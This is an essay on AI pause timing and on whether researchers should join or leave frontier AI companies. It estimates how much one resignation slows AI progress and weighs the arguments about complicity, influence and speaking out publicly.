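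Carlsmith accepts the method but gets a different answer. He uses the current global death rate of 0.75% a year and adds a 0.1% yearly chance that something other than AI destroys civilization. Waiting is then worthwhile if it lowers AI risk by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year, depending on how much weight future people get. He thinks that is easy to achieve for at least a few years.

The death rate makes a big difference even if only existing people count. Bostrom's annual rate of 2.5% comes from spreading deaths evenly over 40 years of remaining life, but far fewer people die each year. If the rate in Bostrom's formula is 0.75% and the risk falls by 10% a year, the risk at which to launch drops from 19% to 6%. Someone who starts from a 20% risk should then wait years instead of eight months. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so 0.75% is too low for a long delay,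 but it is more accurate than 2.5% for a short one.

Carlsmith also disagrees with supporters of a pause who demand a formal proof of safety, or who demand a pause even when the risk is as low as 1%, because the other dangers continue during a pause.

### Pausing when a condition is met

A threshold pause, also called a conditional pause, depends on test results instead of a date. Supporters argue that by the time it began, researchers would have stronger evidence of danger and better models to study. More people would agree to it, since hardly anyone thinks companies should build a system that has been shown to be very dangerous.

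Bostrom's model gives some support to using evidence to decide when to launch. In one version, developers do not know how dangerous their system is and test it repeatedly as safety research advances. The tests are crude enough that a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe passes four times out of five. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average delay from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lower the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, they shorten the delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raise the risk. Testing improves the outcome on balance in both scenarios, but only because the developers in the model obey the results.

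Real developers have been less reliable. Anthropic dropped its conditional pledge in February 2026, and the companies that made promises in Seoul set their own thresholds. The condition can also allow too much risk. The AI Futures Project's example limit is a 1% risk of catastrophe a month for each company, which Gan calculates would add up to an 11% chance over a year. Enforcing the limit would also require assessors to measure the risk, which nobody yet knows how to do with any precision.

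Carlsmith would reapply conditions at each new level of capability, so that nobody has to declare the problem solved for good. He also wants governments to prepare the means of slowing down before they need them, which he calls "building the brakes". The philosopher William MacAskill similarly wrote, in a comment under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that having "the option to slow down AI development" later would be extremely valuable.

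### Grace's case for pausing soon

Many people who favor an eventual pause think it is too early for one now. They fear that if a pause comes before the danger is obvious, the public will conclude that it was pointless and refuse to support another. In 2026 Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, argued that this reasoning is at least as likely to be backwards as right.

She argued that nobody can stop AI development at the exact moment when stopping becomes important, because a pause takes time to put into effect and progress continues meanwhile. Waiting for certainty is also risky, because some models already seem somewhat dangerous, people cannot tell how dangerous the new ones are, and by the time they are sure it will be late to begin a pause.

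Grace's most distinctive claim is that pausing once would make it easier to pause again. A major obstacle is that people think a pause is impossible, and a successful one would prove them wrong. It would also leave working mechanisms in place, along with officials who had already used them. Grace thinks that much of the public dislikes AI but feels powerless to affect it, so people who saw institutions stop it once would demand more.

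Critics pointed to the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments learned a great deal from their first lockdowns but many people came to resent the measures and might resist them next time. A defender of Grace's view replied that lockdowns disrupted everybody's life, whereas most people would hardly notice a pause in AI research. That is a real difference, but investors and AI companies would notice a pause, and they have plenty of influence. Other critics objected that "pause now" could mean many things. A pause by one country that let a rival catch up might well discredit the idea of pausing.

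The US government can act quickly against a company on its own territory, as it showed in 2026 by forcing Anthropic to suspend models for weeks. Agreeing on terms and inspections with China would take much longer. The claim that measures to slow AI take effect slowly is therefore only partly right, and Grace's argument is stronger for an international pause than for a domestic one.

There is little direct evidence on whether political support runs out. The 2023 letter did not stop anyone, and critics said its authors had lost credibility, yet three years later more than 1,300 people signed the employees' request for tools to slow down. That suggests an unsuccessful call for a pause does not use up support, but an actual pause would impose burdens that a letter does not. Anthropic's recent training delay of at least six weeks is a closer test. If Anthropic delays another model, or a rival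 delays one of its own, that would be some evidence that Grace's view holds for companies. It would be a poor guide to how governments would act, because Anthropic needed no inspectors, new laws or foreign agreement to delay its own model.

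## How much one researcher's choice changes the pace

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks came from a decision about a whole training run. When one capabilities researcher resigns, the company normally loses far less time. A rough estimate is

delay = e × s × (1 − r) × T

- s is the person's share of effective research labour. Someone who does twice as much useful work as a colleague has twice the share.
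- r is replaceability, the share of the person's contribution that someone else would supply if they left.
- e is the percentage change in the speed of progress for each one per cent change in labour.
- T is the period considered, such as the time the person would otherwise have stayed.

The resignation removes a fraction s of the labour, and other people make up a fraction r of that loss, so labour falls by s × (1 − r). Multiplying this by e gives the fall in speed, and multiplying the result by T gives the days of progress lost.

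Suppose 3,000 equally productive researchers drive progress and one of them leaves. Assume that others would supply 80% of that person's work, that e is 0.4, and that the period is three years, or 1,095 days. Labour falls by one part in 15,000 and speed by one part in 37,500, so after three years progress is about 42 minutes behind. The departure of a researcher as productive as a hundred ordinary ones would cause a delay of about three days. If all 3,000 work for the same company, these delays affect only that company, not its rivals.

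### Whether people or computing power set the pace

AI progress comes partly from training models with more compute and partly from better software, which includes training methods and data. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that each accounts for half of recent progress. A researcher's resignation mainly affects the software half, because the company keeps its chips.

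Software progress also needs compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

A 1% drop in labour then slows software progress by about 0.55%. If software provides half of all progress, the overall pace drops by about 0.28%, so e is 0.28.

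Even that may be too high for a resignation. Making every researcher 10% faster achieves more than hiring 10% more of them, because people who work in parallel duplicate each other's efforts and wait for each other's results, a point Davidson and Houlden also make. When notfnofn asked in *notfnofn's shortform* how many researchers would have to quit to halve the pace of frontier AI, one commenter's reply assumed that, for modest changes in staff, useful labour grows only with about the square root of headcount. If Greenblatt's formula does not already allow for this, e is about 0.14, roughly a third of the figure in the illustration.

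The interviews in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) also suggest that e is fairly low. In March 2024 the interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that their employer had 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Most thought that the time needed to run experiments would be the main constraint, and one said there was already a backlog of experiments because of limited compute. The researchers guessed that this 900-fold increase in labour would make progress 2 to 20 times as fast, which corresponds to an e between 0.10 and 0.44.

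Five people is a tiny sample, and the effect of a huge increase in labour is a poor guide to the effect of a small loss. With that much labour, most of it would be waiting for chips, so e is probably higher at a company's normal staffing level. The value of e also depends on the type of work. The researchers said small experiments usually take longer to code than to run, so people matter more in those than in the largest experiments.

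### How unequal researchers are

Several people in notfnofn's discussion thought that a few researchers matter far more than the rest. One estimated that the top researchers are 10 to 50 times as valuable as the weakest ones in good standing, even without counting once-in-a-career insights. Another guessed that a lab owes most of its success to a few dozen people, and that about 100 people at each lab are very difficult to replace. These are informal impressions, but they suggest that a researcher worth a hundred ordinary ones would be exceptional even among the best.

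notfnofn asked whether 20% of the researchers might do 80% of the useful work. In that case, each of the top 600 in the illustration would count for four average researchers, and each of the other 2,400 for a quarter of one. The delay would be almost three hours for someone in the top group and about ten minutes for anyone else.

Better researchers, however, speed up progress less than in proportion to their talent, because they still have to wait for experiments to finish. According to another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated that making everyone as good as the best researcher would speed up progress in algorithms by 2.5 times, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 9.

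Outsiders can't easily tell who the most important people are, because job titles are only a rough guide. A person can also be more or less important than their job. Some critical jobs are fairly easy to fill, but an engineer who built an entire subsystem might be one of a few dozen people in the world who could do it well. An adviser therefore has to judge s and r separately.

### How quickly a company fills the gap

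A replaceability of 0.8 could mean that the post stays empty for seven months out of three years and then goes to someone equally good, or that the company immediately hires a replacement who is permanently 20% less productive. The company loses about the same amount of work either way.

There is little public evidence on how fast frontier companies replace people who leave. One of notfnofn's commenters inferred from the companies' rapid growth that their weaker researchers are easy to replace, and said that plenty of good-enough applicants were waiting. But rapid growth could also mean that a company already hires every good applicant it can find. Such a company would have hired the next one anyway, so a resignation leaves it one person short, and r is close to zero except for whatever work colleagues can take on. By contrast, a company with a fixed number of posts fills a vacancy with someone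 it would otherwise have turned away. The queue of applicants suggests that fixed posts are the better description for ordinary researchers, but companies may already hire all the most talented people they can find.

The effect of a resignation also depends on where the replacement comes from. If the company hires from a rival, the rival then has a vacancy to fill. If it hires a safety researcher to do capabilities work, the resignation takes one person away from safety research and hardly slows capabilities work.

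### AI's growing share of the work

The most detailed evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up.

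Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion.

Tadepalli disputes the 80% figure. When AI makes researchers more productive, their company has a good reason to give them more compute for experiments, and that compute causes some of the speed-up. Accounting for this extra compute brings AI's share of the speed-up below half. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but training compute is only part of the compute researchers use.

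If AI alone has doubled the pace, it must have multiplied research labour by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in steps:

1. Training compute is not growing any faster, so software must be improving about 2 to 3 times as fast as before.
2. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, the speed of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Labour must then have grown 4 to 9 times.
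3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the increase needed by now may be about 10 times.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. She thinks Anthropic probably could not have achieved the same speed-up by hiring more people, however many it hired. If so, headcount affects the pace much less than the speed of each researcher does.

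Earlier estimates of the gain were lower. Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. Thomas Kwa of METR concluded from a similar figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, but noted that some colleagues disagreed (Kwa, 2026). In a survey by METR (2026), respondents' median estimate of the increase in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew from past studies that people overestimate such gains.

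These multipliers don't change s if everyone benefits equally. If all 3,000 researchers get ten times as much done, losing one of them still removes 1/3,000 of the labour. The share falls only when agents do research that doesn't depend on any particular person. METR found that AI working without people at Anthropic could not yet make major advances in the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw early signs that this might soon change.

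In July, METR had also tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement. Agents working alone were better value than people only on budgets of at most about $3,000. The best agents used GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken.

Agents do make people easier to replace. When someone leaves, a colleague can take over their agents the same day, so the company loses only that person's judgement in directing them. The relevant period may also be shorter than three years, because a human researcher's resignation no longer delays progress once AI can do all the research. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation of METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement less than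 a year away. Such forecasts are very uncertain, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The table shows how much the illustrative delay depends on these inputs.

| Change to the illustration | Delay |
|---|---|
| None | 42 minutes |
| e = 0.14, because extra people add less than extra speed | 15 minutes |
| r = 0.9, because colleagues take over the person's agents | 21 minutes |
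| T = 365 days, because AI takes over the research after a year | 14 minutes |
| All three of these changes | 2.5 minutes |
| s = 1/30, for someone who counts for a hundred researchers | 2.9 days |
| s = 1/30 and r = 0.2, because hardly anyone else could do the work | 12 days |

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula spreads a person's contribution evenly over time, which makes no sense for someone whose main contribution is one rare idea. A better estimate is the chance of having the idea multiplied by how long everyone else would take to find it. A one-in-1,000 chance of an idea that others would need six months to find gives an expected delay of over four hours, about six times the illustrative delay.

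Leaving a company doesn't necessarily stop it from using such an idea. Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun invented Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training, and AI developers have since adopted it widely. A researcher who resigns and then publishes a good idea could speed up the whole field.

The formula also fails when a large part of the workforce leaves, because it treats the relationship between labour and speed as a straight line, which works only for small losses. In answer to notfnofn's question, a commenter modelled what would happen if researchers left at random and companies did not hire extra people to replace them. In the median case, about 94% of researchers had to leave to halve the pace, and the middle 60% of results ran from 85% to 99%. The median corresponds to an e of about 0.25. With that value, the straight-line formula predicts that losing 94%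 of researchers would slow the pace by only 24%, rather than 50%.

The commenter did not trust the model at such extremes, because in it companies could keep expanding their compute with hardly anyone left to run it. It would also take fewer departures if the best people left. One commenter, who admitted having no relevant expertise, guessed that between 25 and 1,000 departures would be enough.

Companies would normally hire replacements until they ran out of good applicants, as in the earlier example of a company with 50. If replaceability then falls from 0.8 to zero, each further resignation causes five times as much delay. Multiplying 42 minutes by the number of people leaving would therefore underestimate the effect of a mass resignation.

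The formula counts the labour a company loses when a researcher moves to a rival, but not the labour the rival gains. The gain is small if the rival would otherwise have hired someone just as good, but it could exceed the loss if the researcher brings knowledge the rival lacks. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's study as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Researchers who saw that information still know it when they change jobs, even if a contract forbids them to share it. Moving from the leading company to one that is catching up might slow the leader by minutes and bring the follower forward by days. An adviser therefore needs to know where a researcher plans to go next. For example, Coxon's move from OpenAI to Anthropic affected the pace differently from his later departure from the industry.

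### Whether a tiny delay matters

A 42-minute delay may still matter if the world's future depends on how AI development goes. If each extra year of preparation lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point, then 42 minutes, or about 1/12,500 of a year, lowers it by about one in 1.25 million. With 8 billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving about 6,400 lives on average, which is more than is at stake in almost any career decision.

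The same method also makes the harm from waiting look enormous. About 5,000 people die worldwide every 42 minutes, and if Bostrom is right about what superintelligence could do for medicine, an earlier launch might have saved many of them. If a year's preparation lowers the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, the delay saves 640 lives instead of 6,400. Large stakes therefore don't show that a researcher should leave, because they magnify the harm from a delay as well as the benefit.

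A critic could object that this reasoning gives no firm guidance. The longest delay in the table, 12 days, is almost 7,000 times the shortest, 2.5 minutes, and people also disagree about whether a delay is good. The method also leads to odd conclusions about everyday decisions. By the same arithmetic, an ordinary researcher who takes an extra month's holiday with nobody covering for them delays AI by about six minutes and saves almost 900 lives.

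A defender could answer that people often act on small chances of large effects, as when they vote in a national election. Someone who accepts that reasoning can't dismiss a resignation just because its expected effect is small. But the defender also has to accept the conclusion about holidays, or explain why a resignation is different.

The estimate is more useful for comparing ways to slow AI down, because the disputed value of a day's delay is the same for each of them. Suppose that a researcher who left to work on policy would have a one in 10,000 chance of bringing about a one-year slowdown. That chance equals an expected delay of about 53 minutes, slightly more than the resignation itself would cause. An ordinary researcher who wants to slow AI down therefore has at least as much reason to think about what to do next as about the gap they would leave. One of the hundred or so researchers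 who are hardest to replace might cause days of delay just by leaving. Either could also stay or leave for reasons unrelated to the pace, such as influence inside the company or a refusal to take part in work they think is wrong.

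## Other reasons for and against working at an AI company

A researcher who accepts that resigning would delay AI by less than an hour still has to decide whether to take or keep the job. Most published advice on that decision is about the work itself, how the job would affect their judgement, and how much they could change from inside the company.

### What advisers recommend

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (June 2023, substantially updated August 2024) is a career review by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people who want to do as much good as they can with their work. Its verdict is "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours thinks that a job at one of these companies is the most useful thing some of its readers could do, but that other jobs there might be extremely harmful.

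It favours jobs in technical safety research, some kinds of governance work, the design of rules for releasing models safely, and information security, such as protecting model weights from theft. In its view, people can reduce risk in these jobs even if their employer makes the world more dangerous overall. It advises against almost all other jobs, including research to make models more powerful, marketing, sales, fundraising and human resources, unless readers trust the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping them. Sales work, for example, brings in money that pays for the next model.

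The review's comparison of companies is out of date. It cites ratings that put Anthropic first on avoiding extreme risks, but those ratings predate Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause. 80,000 Hours also discloses that Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours belongs to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. The review warns people against most of the jobs at these companies, but it also links to a list of their vacancies.

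80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, an undated page that cites works from 2026, accompanies a video about OpenAI. It is addressed partly to employees of all the frontier companies, and says they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". It gives three examples of how OpenAI staff have used theirs. In one, OpenAI gave clarifications and commitments to employees who complained about its political activities. The other two are people who left: Jade Leung became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project.

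For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked 22 experts whether people who want to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance capabilities, and eleven answered. The page has no date, but one expert wrote of GPT-4 as a future model, so the answers are probably from early 2023 or before. One expert thought nobody had any plan for surviving AGI, and that people should either make sure their work wasn't contributing to the destruction of humanity or not work. Another thought the effective altruism community worried too much about speeding up capabilities, because one engineer's effect is usually small and easy to outweigh.

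A third expert cared most about trust between the companies. This expert would approve of someone taking a capabilities job if they could, without deception, make one leading company think it 1% less likely that another would betray it after building transformative AI first. A 0.1% reduction might not be enough. Nobody could measure such a change, so the threshold is useful mainly for describing what the job would have to achieve.

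The experts also disagreed about seniority. One thought that junior employees gain more in skills than they add to capabilities, and warned against some senior jobs, such as raising money for a company. Another would approve of taking a capabilities job to lobby for safety only if the job was very senior. Both could be right, because senior people can do more to help or harm safety. The argument about skills has weakened since then, because training as a junior researcher for a later career in safety helps only if that career begins before AI can do the work.

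### The case for refusing

In 80,000 Hours's version of the argument from complicity, there is a strong common-sense case against doing a job you think is harmful, even if someone else would do it anyway. For example, a getaway driver isn't excused because the gang could have found another driver. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) applies the idea to engineers in general and compares Coxon with a Facebook employee who read the company's internal research on the harm its products did and had to decide what to do about it.

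On 8 October, Bengio (2026) published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, a letter to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He asked whether they wanted to be part of an effort that might be pushing humanity towards the brink. He said he was not judging those who stayed, and conceded that they had real reasons to stay.

Some people extend the objection to safety jobs, because they think no one should belong to an organisation that endangers everyone, whatever their role. Carlsmith disagrees. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but says he could be right to work there even if it didn't, provided his own work did good. He knows safety researchers at companies he considers worse, and thinks they are right to be there. The dispute is about whether people are responsible only for their own acts or also for those of the organisation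 they join. Even on Carlsmith's view, safety researchers have to check what their work leads to. 80,000 Hours gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Researchers developed it to control models, but it arguably sped up the whole field.

A second objection is that good people make a bad company look respectable. Carlsmith worried that his joining would signal more approval of Anthropic than he felt, and wrote a long public explanation partly to prevent that. In *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a researcher about to join a frontier company's safety team lists "safetywashing" among the drawbacks, meaning that a company uses safety research for publicity when it makes nothing safer. Some critics add that the companies justify the race by pointing to their alignment teams, so politicians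 would take notice if the teams resigned together. Others doubt this, because most people who do ordinary product work, such as stopping models from flattering users, would stay, and a company could relabel that work as alignment research.

The third objection is that pay and colleagues distort people's judgement. Employees often receive shares that reward them for staying, an arrangement known as golden handcuffs. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Friendships may influence people's judgement as much as money does. One of the anonymous experts would not be surprised if someone joined a company to learn, made friends there and came to think the risk was overblown, without hearing any argument that would have convinced them at the start.

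Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes motivated reasoning from experience. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and left about three months before publishing the letter on 26 November 2026. According to the letter, Anthropic's case for staying ahead depends on distrusting its rivals, so employees who thought better of OpenAI had to think worse of their own work. Zarkesh recognised the full extent of this motivated reasoning only after leaving. Bengio admits that he reasoned in the same way as an academic researcher, believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. His case suggests that people can do this without owning company shares.

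These accounts come from people who changed their minds, and people who examined their doubts and stayed seldom write such letters. People who leave are also influenced by the new people around them. Zarkesh's opinions shifted during hundreds of conversations outside Anthropic, and Bengio's letter invites readers to join organisations like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025. A risk of bias doesn't establish whether the insiders are wrong, but it is a good reason to take precautions before joining. 80,000 Hours recommends keeping friends and savings that don't depend on the company. *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) recommends announcing your red lines publicly before you start. You could still move them later, but other people would notice.

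### The case for joining or staying

Some safety research needs models that the public can't use or experiments that only a large company can afford. Insiders can also get their results into products more directly, because their managers' job includes promoting useful work, whereas an outside researcher has to publish an idea and hope that someone at the company reads it. But *Reasons for and against* points out that most of the promising safety research programmes began outside AI companies. For example, AI control, which develops ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, came from the nonprofit Redwood Research. Access is therefore a better reason to join a company for someone who wants to test or improve the newest models than for someone with an unusual idea of their own.

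Insiders also learn of dangers before the public does. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, warns that a company could lose control of its systems without anyone outside ever knowing. Benton responded by leaving for METR to help build independent checks. Anthropic now gives outside evaluators access much like an employee's, so a job there is no longer the only way to see what is happening inside the company, although very few outsiders get that access. Knowing early is useful only to people who can act on it. Companies may keep the most sensitive results from junior staff, and a whistleblower usually gets one chance, which they could waste by speaking too soon or too late.

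The evidence on whether employees influence decisions is mixed. In 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, and he regained control after employees threatened to leave. In spring 2024, several senior members of the company's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people, resigned over a lack of support. OpenAI had publicly promised the team's work 20% of its compute, but the team reportedly never got it. OpenAI dissolved the team after they left. Employees had power when much of the workforce wanted the same thing and could potentially move to Microsoft, but a small group that wanted something expensive did not. 80,000 Hours thinks influence should be a bonus and not a main reason for joining.

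Benton says former colleagues who work on safety face a dilemma. If their companies stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Halberstadt argues similarly about individuals, saying that if someone turns down an alignment job, it will go to an equally good engineer who doesn't care about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster), and the company will be just as fast but less careful.

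How much this matters depends on who applies. If ten worried people leave a safety team and half of their replacements are equally worried, the team has lost five worried people. If all of the replacements are, it has lost none. *Reasons for and against* says that far more people want to join these teams than the companies can hire, and presumably many of them apply because they are worried. But 80,000 Hours says such jobs can be very hard to fill, in which case the team would lose skill as well as concern. Halberstadt's equally skilled but indifferent replacement seems more likely in ordinary engineering than on a safety team.

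People who leave over safety can also gather at another company. Seven OpenAI employees left in 2021 to start Anthropic, partly because of disagreements about safety. Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely as OpenAI's to sign the July statement on its first day. The departures may well have made OpenAI less cautious, but they created a competitor more worried about safety, which has itself sped up the race. Carlsmith joined Anthropic even though he accepts that it may already employ too many of the people who work on AI safety, which encourages groupthink.

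Another problem with the argument is that it would justify staying however badly a company behaved, since a less worried person could always take the job. Anyone who stays for this reason therefore needs to decide in advance what would make them leave.

### The "Race to the Top"

Amodei gives a reason for joining that depends on how the whole company behaves. In his "Race to the Top", a company can show that responsible practices are possible and use competition to make its rivals adopt them. This is different from racing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Other companies can copy the safety techniques the company publishes, and its analyses of the risks help the public supervise the industry.

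He describes recruitment in the most detail. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which one it was. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Fortune (2024) described the same effect on recruitment when Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's superalignment team, moved to Anthropic for a similar job. Experienced researchers could reportedly get pay packages of up to $10 million, so a company that could attract them with its safety record had a real advantage.

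Amodei admits a tension in the strategy. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead, and that its record justifies the strategy overall. He does not estimate how much Anthropic has sped up its rivals, so readers can't weigh that against the practices those rivals copied.

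It is also hard to tell how much rivals copied Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced frameworks similar to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy within about a year of its publication, and 80,000 Hours thinks the policy influenced them. *Two Anthropics*, a 2026 blog post, replies that all three companies faced the same pressure from regulators, which could explain the resemblance. The Seoul promises, which governments helped to arrange, are an example of that pressure. If Anthropic's pledge to pause did encourage others to make promises, dropping it may have encouraged them to make weaker ones.

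Zarkesh mainly objects that a company can justify almost anything if it must stay ahead to do good. According to the letter, Anthropic at first doubted whether it should do capabilities research, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and finally came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Zarkesh gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for recently delaying training and for moving capabilities researchers to safety work, but finds its overall effect on the world hard to justify.

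EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) also reports the letter's point that Anthropic's example may have little effect on rivals without trust and cooperation. This matters less for recruitment, because a company doesn't need to trust Anthropic to want the same engineers, but it is a serious problem for practices that put a company behind its competitors.

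A candidate can use Amodei's mechanism without joining Anthropic, by turning down every frontier company and telling each one why. This sends the same kind of message, though no rival gains from it.

### Saying publicly that a stop would be better

An employee can stay at an AI company and still say that nobody should be building AGI now. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (September 2025), Bagiński and Buteau argue that many safety researchers at AI companies would prefer a ban on AGI to the present race and should say so openly. They want these researchers to explain that a saner world would coordinate not to build AGI until it knew how to do so safely.

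Supporters think the exact message matters. Politicians have often heard that AI is risky, but they have less often heard an employee ask them to shut down every AI company, including the employee's own. Some take the lack of such requests to mean that the fear isn't serious. Sceptics once doubted that even 50 employees would speak out. The July statement showed that many more will speak publicly, although it asked only for tools that would make a slowdown possible.

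An employee can call for all AI companies to stop together and keep working at one without being a hypocrite. The usual retort, as Coxon put it, is "if they truly believe this, why are they still building it?" But a hypocrite breaks a rule that they claim to follow, and this employee has not said that one person should stop alone. Similarly, the owner of a fishing boat can want a catch limit for every boat and keep fishing until there is one. He would be a hypocrite if he lobbied against the limit in private or cheated once it began. The charge of hypocrisy would be fair against an employee who said the work was wrong whatever others did, or who helped the company fight restrictions that the employee had called for. It is weakest against safety staff, because many of them could continue their work during a pause.

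Someone who works at an AI company while supporting a pause may not be a hypocrite but could still be complicit in the harm, just as the boat owner may be consistent and still contribute to overfishing.

Working at an AI company can make a person's warnings about AI less credible or more so. Some listeners will assume that anyone so well paid can't be very frightened, but an employee with shares who asks for a stop is arguing against their own financial interest. Antonin, who admires refusal, quotes Hubinger's estimate of the danger as confirmation of Coxon's warning, and the estimate was useful for this because Hubinger still worked at the company.

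Speaking out may reduce a person's influence at work. Press offices control who gives interviews, and senior managers may come to see safety researchers as troublemakers. Some researchers therefore prefer internal memos, which colleagues will read but journalists probably won't. Supporters of speaking publicly answer that researchers whose company won't let them politely say what they believe should doubt how much influence they have, and consider leaving and saying why. But such a restriction is weaker evidence than this suggests, because the people who run a press office rarely decide whether a model is safe. Researchers can also negotiate their freedom to speak before joining. Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that he would need approval only for writing about his work there, and could otherwise write freely if he made clear that he was speaking for himself. He would regard losing that freedom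 in practice as a strong reason to leave.

### If an international pause were impossible, or certain

Some of these reasons depend on what governments will do. The table compares a world where everyone knows an international pause will never happen with one where an effective pause is certain to begin soon.

| Reason | Pause impossible | Pause certain |
|---|---|---|
| Complicity | Survives | Survives for work done before the pause, but is weaker because the danger is smaller |
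| Lending the company legitimacy | Survives in part, because false reassurance could still weaken other rules | Mostly disappears, unless it affects when the pause ends |
| Biased judgement | Survives | Survives, since governments would probably ask insiders whether it was safe to resume |
| Access for safety research | Survives and becomes more important | Survives, because somebody has to use the extra time |
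| Early knowledge | Survives | Survives, partly because insiders could report cheating |
| Influence on decisions | Survives and becomes more important | Survives for models already in use, but matters less for new ones |
| Fear of less worried replacements | Survives and becomes more important | Much weaker, because the rules bind them too |
| Race to the Top | Survives, along with the tension over speed | Less necessary, because governments set the most important limits |
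| A public call for a stop | Loses its direct purpose | No longer needed to win the pause, but could help to keep it going |

Publicly calling for a pause has some value even if a pause is impossible. Supporters argue that officials who understand how frightened the researchers are will make better decisions about other policies, such as requiring companies to report accidents. An employee who knew a pause would never happen could still honestly say the world would be better off with one.

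The prospect of a pause matters most to someone who stays only because a replacement would be worse. They could reasonably keep a capabilities job if there were no prospect of a pause, but leave it if there were. A security engineer who protects model weights would have much less reason to change plans, because thieves would want the weights either way, and a stolen model might be worth even more during a pause.

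## Why individual and company decisions do not add up to a pause

Someone who stays at an AI company because a replacement would be worse assumes that the company will keep going without them. That assumption is usually right, and if the whole company stopped, its rivals would probably keep going.

### From one resignation to a slower industry

If 60 of the invented company's 1,000 researchers resign and it can replace only 50, it loses 1% of its research labour. If that slows its progress by 0.4%, as in the earlier illustration, it ends the year about a day and a half behind where it would have been. But if ten of the 60 join a rival and all the replacements come from outside the industry, the industry as a whole loses no research labour.

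If the managers stop all capabilities research instead, the company has no reason to hire replacements, but staff who disagree with the decision can still take their skills to a rival. The company can reduce these losses by giving them other work. Anthropic moved more than 100 staff to safety work at about the time it delayed its next model, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

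Companies also face pressure from investors, who have paid for chips and data centres because they expect better models. If one company stops, its customers may switch to another whose models are still improving, leaving the company that stopped with less money for its next training run. A slowdown would also affect people outside the industry, since Axios reports that about 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI.

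Competitors limit how much delay even a determined company can achieve by pausing. Suppose company A would build a dangerous model on 1 June, B on 1 August and C on 1 September. If only A pauses for six months, B builds the first dangerous model just two months later than A would have. If A and B both pause, C builds it three months later. The delay reaches the full six months only if C pauses too, so C's decision adds more time than A's or B's, even though C is in last place.

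Real followers are less independent than this. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing the leaders would also slow the Chinese companies that copy them, because they would have weaker models to learn from and worse methods to steal. A's pause might then gain more than two months. But B would reach the danger point sooner if it hired A's researchers and won A's customers.

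### "I will stop" and "I will stop if the others do"

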